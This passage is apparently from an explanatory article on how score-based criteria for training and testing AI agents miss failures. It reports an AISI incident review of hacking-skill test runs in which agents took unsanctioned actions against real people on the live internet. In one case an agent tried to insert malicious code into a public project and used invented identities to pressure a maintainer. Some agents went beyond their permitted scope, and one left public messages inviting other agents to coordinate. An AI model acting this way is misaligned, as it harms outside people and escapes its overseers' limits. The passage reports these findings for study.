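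Training for the highest minimum score is not a safe substitute for training on regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that maximizing the minimum score can teach an agent the wrong goal when even the best attainable return is low in some mazes. Adding the fifth task to the running example caused the same problem.

### Actions that no task score records

All of these criteria are calculated from scores, so they miss any failure that the scores leave out. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found an example in July 2026 while comparing two simulated computer networks that it uses to test models' hacking skills. Its agents had to solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people or organizations.

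In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI discovered the incident because its security team noticed unusual network traffic. A score for solving the challenge would have been the same whether or not the agent had tried to deceive anyone.

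AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, so the figures don't describe the products the public uses. It also hadn't told the agents to stay away from real people. In some runs a faulty prompt made the challenge appear unsolvable within the permitted scope, but agents sometimes went beyond that scope even with correct instructions.

The overall rate of 8% depends on the mix of models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two, both in one run:

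| | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The 44 runs without such actions were not independent. If they had been, they would put the average rate for the other five models below about 7% at 95% confidence. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left there, so behaviour in one run made similar behaviour more likely in the next.
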